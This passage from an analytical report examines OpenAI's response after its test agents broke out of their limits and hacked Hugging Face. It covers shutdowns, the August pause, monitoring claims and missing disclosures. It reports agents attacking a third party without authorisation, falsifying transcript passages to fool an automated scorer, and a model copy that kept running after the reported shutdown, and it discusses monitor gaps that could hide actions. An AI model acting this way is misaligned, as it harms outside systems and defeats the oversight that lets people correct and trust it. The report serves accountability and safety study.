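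The report of 23 July was therefore wrong or incomplete. A little-used copy can easily keep running unnoticed. OpenAI doesn't explain why the main model's training and use ended two days after the reported shutdown, or say whether the last copy did any harm.

The model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so shutting it down would have disrupted few people outside the company. There was also good reason to stop more than the hacking test, because the message board had started in May during ordinary training tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's broader restrictions on running code and reaching the internet probably reduced the danger while the company looked for the remaining copies, but it has not said how far the restrictions applied to the last copy.

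OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It is also defining who may pause or isolate a system and who may approve its return to service. A stop rule should specify what it covers and name who can act on it. OpenAI's July response was weak on both points, and these plans address them.

### The August pause

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

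OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had first announced a pause in some work earlier in August, after assessing Astra.

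The contrast with June is weak evidence that writing a rule in advance helps. OpenAI paused development when it had a policy that named the trigger and the response, but let the hacking test continue when it apparently had none. However, by August the company had suffered a public embarrassment that would have made anyone more cautious. The pause also concerned what future models might do, whereas the on-call staff in June were dealing with agents that had already broken out of their limits.

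OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before ending the hold on the largest run, but it did not publish how much would be enough. This let the company use its judgement about an unfamiliar risk, but outsiders could not tell whether it had met its own standard or lowered it.

OpenAI restarted work in stages. Forkast reports that some lower-risk training related to Astra had partly resumed by mid-August, when Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The largest run was still on hold on 26 August. A week later OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the pause delayed the release, the delay was probably a matter of weeks, but OpenAI had not published an original release date.

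OpenAI paused training again after another model reached the internet in September. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new setup as offline. It is unclear whether the resumed training included the large run on hold in August.

The September breach is evidence that the August work, which was supposed to close such gaps, fell short. But the response was much faster than in July, when more than 11 days passed between the agents' first internet access after the restart and the order to stop their tests. In September, the model was off in under three hours.

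### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing is plausible because the agents reached the internet about three days before they got any data out of Hugging Face's servers. The monitor could have missed the first two days and the claim would still be true. Some of the agents were also very open in their written reasoning, and one noted that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised.

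But the company made this judgement about its own product, after it knew what to look for. In its review of old training runs, OpenAI tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour the incident had revealed. If that tuning also improved the system it now uses, the system's success on this incident is a poor guide to how it would do on a different one. OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the claim. In a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, a monitor that flagged 1 percent of harmless runs would raise hundreds of false alarms.

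No outsider has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. In about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts they examined, they found small passages that the agents had falsified to try to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. One of the monitoring gaps that METR and Redwood Research reported in October could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

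A well-timed page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June an alert reached the on-call staff, and they understood roughly what the agents were doing. The 30-minute rule might therefore have made more difference than a better detector. The alert was true, so nobody could have proved it false, and the rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed it as a violation of a critical boundary.

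### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI says that its new controls came at "great cost" and delayed its research, but it has not published a figure for any of the stops, so outsiders cannot work out its real threshold for stopping. The $1 million and $20 million used above are only illustrative. If stopping the test in June would have cost $10 million, staff would have been justified in stopping only if they expected at least half of such episodes to lead to a break-in.

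Stopping would probably do more harm at a hospital or a wholesaler than at OpenAI, because people are waiting for the work. But OpenAI had more reason than most companies to expect trouble, since few others remove an agent's safeguards on purpose or give it an impossible hacking task.

This record covers only one company, and it exists because the decision to continue turned out badly. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A full account of those cases could show how often responders let agents continue and nothing serious happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI.

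Most of what outsiders know about the decisions comes from OpenAI, which had lawyers involved in its response and faces official inquiries. The independent review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or repair plans, so nobody has independently assessed why staff let the test continue in June or resumed it in July. Forlini notes that OpenAI left the exact instructions it gave the agents out of its account. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence.

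Regulators may struggle to get the missing information. According to The Next Web, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market, and the research model never was. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents. Those documents could show what the on-call staff knew about the May sighting when they let the test continue.
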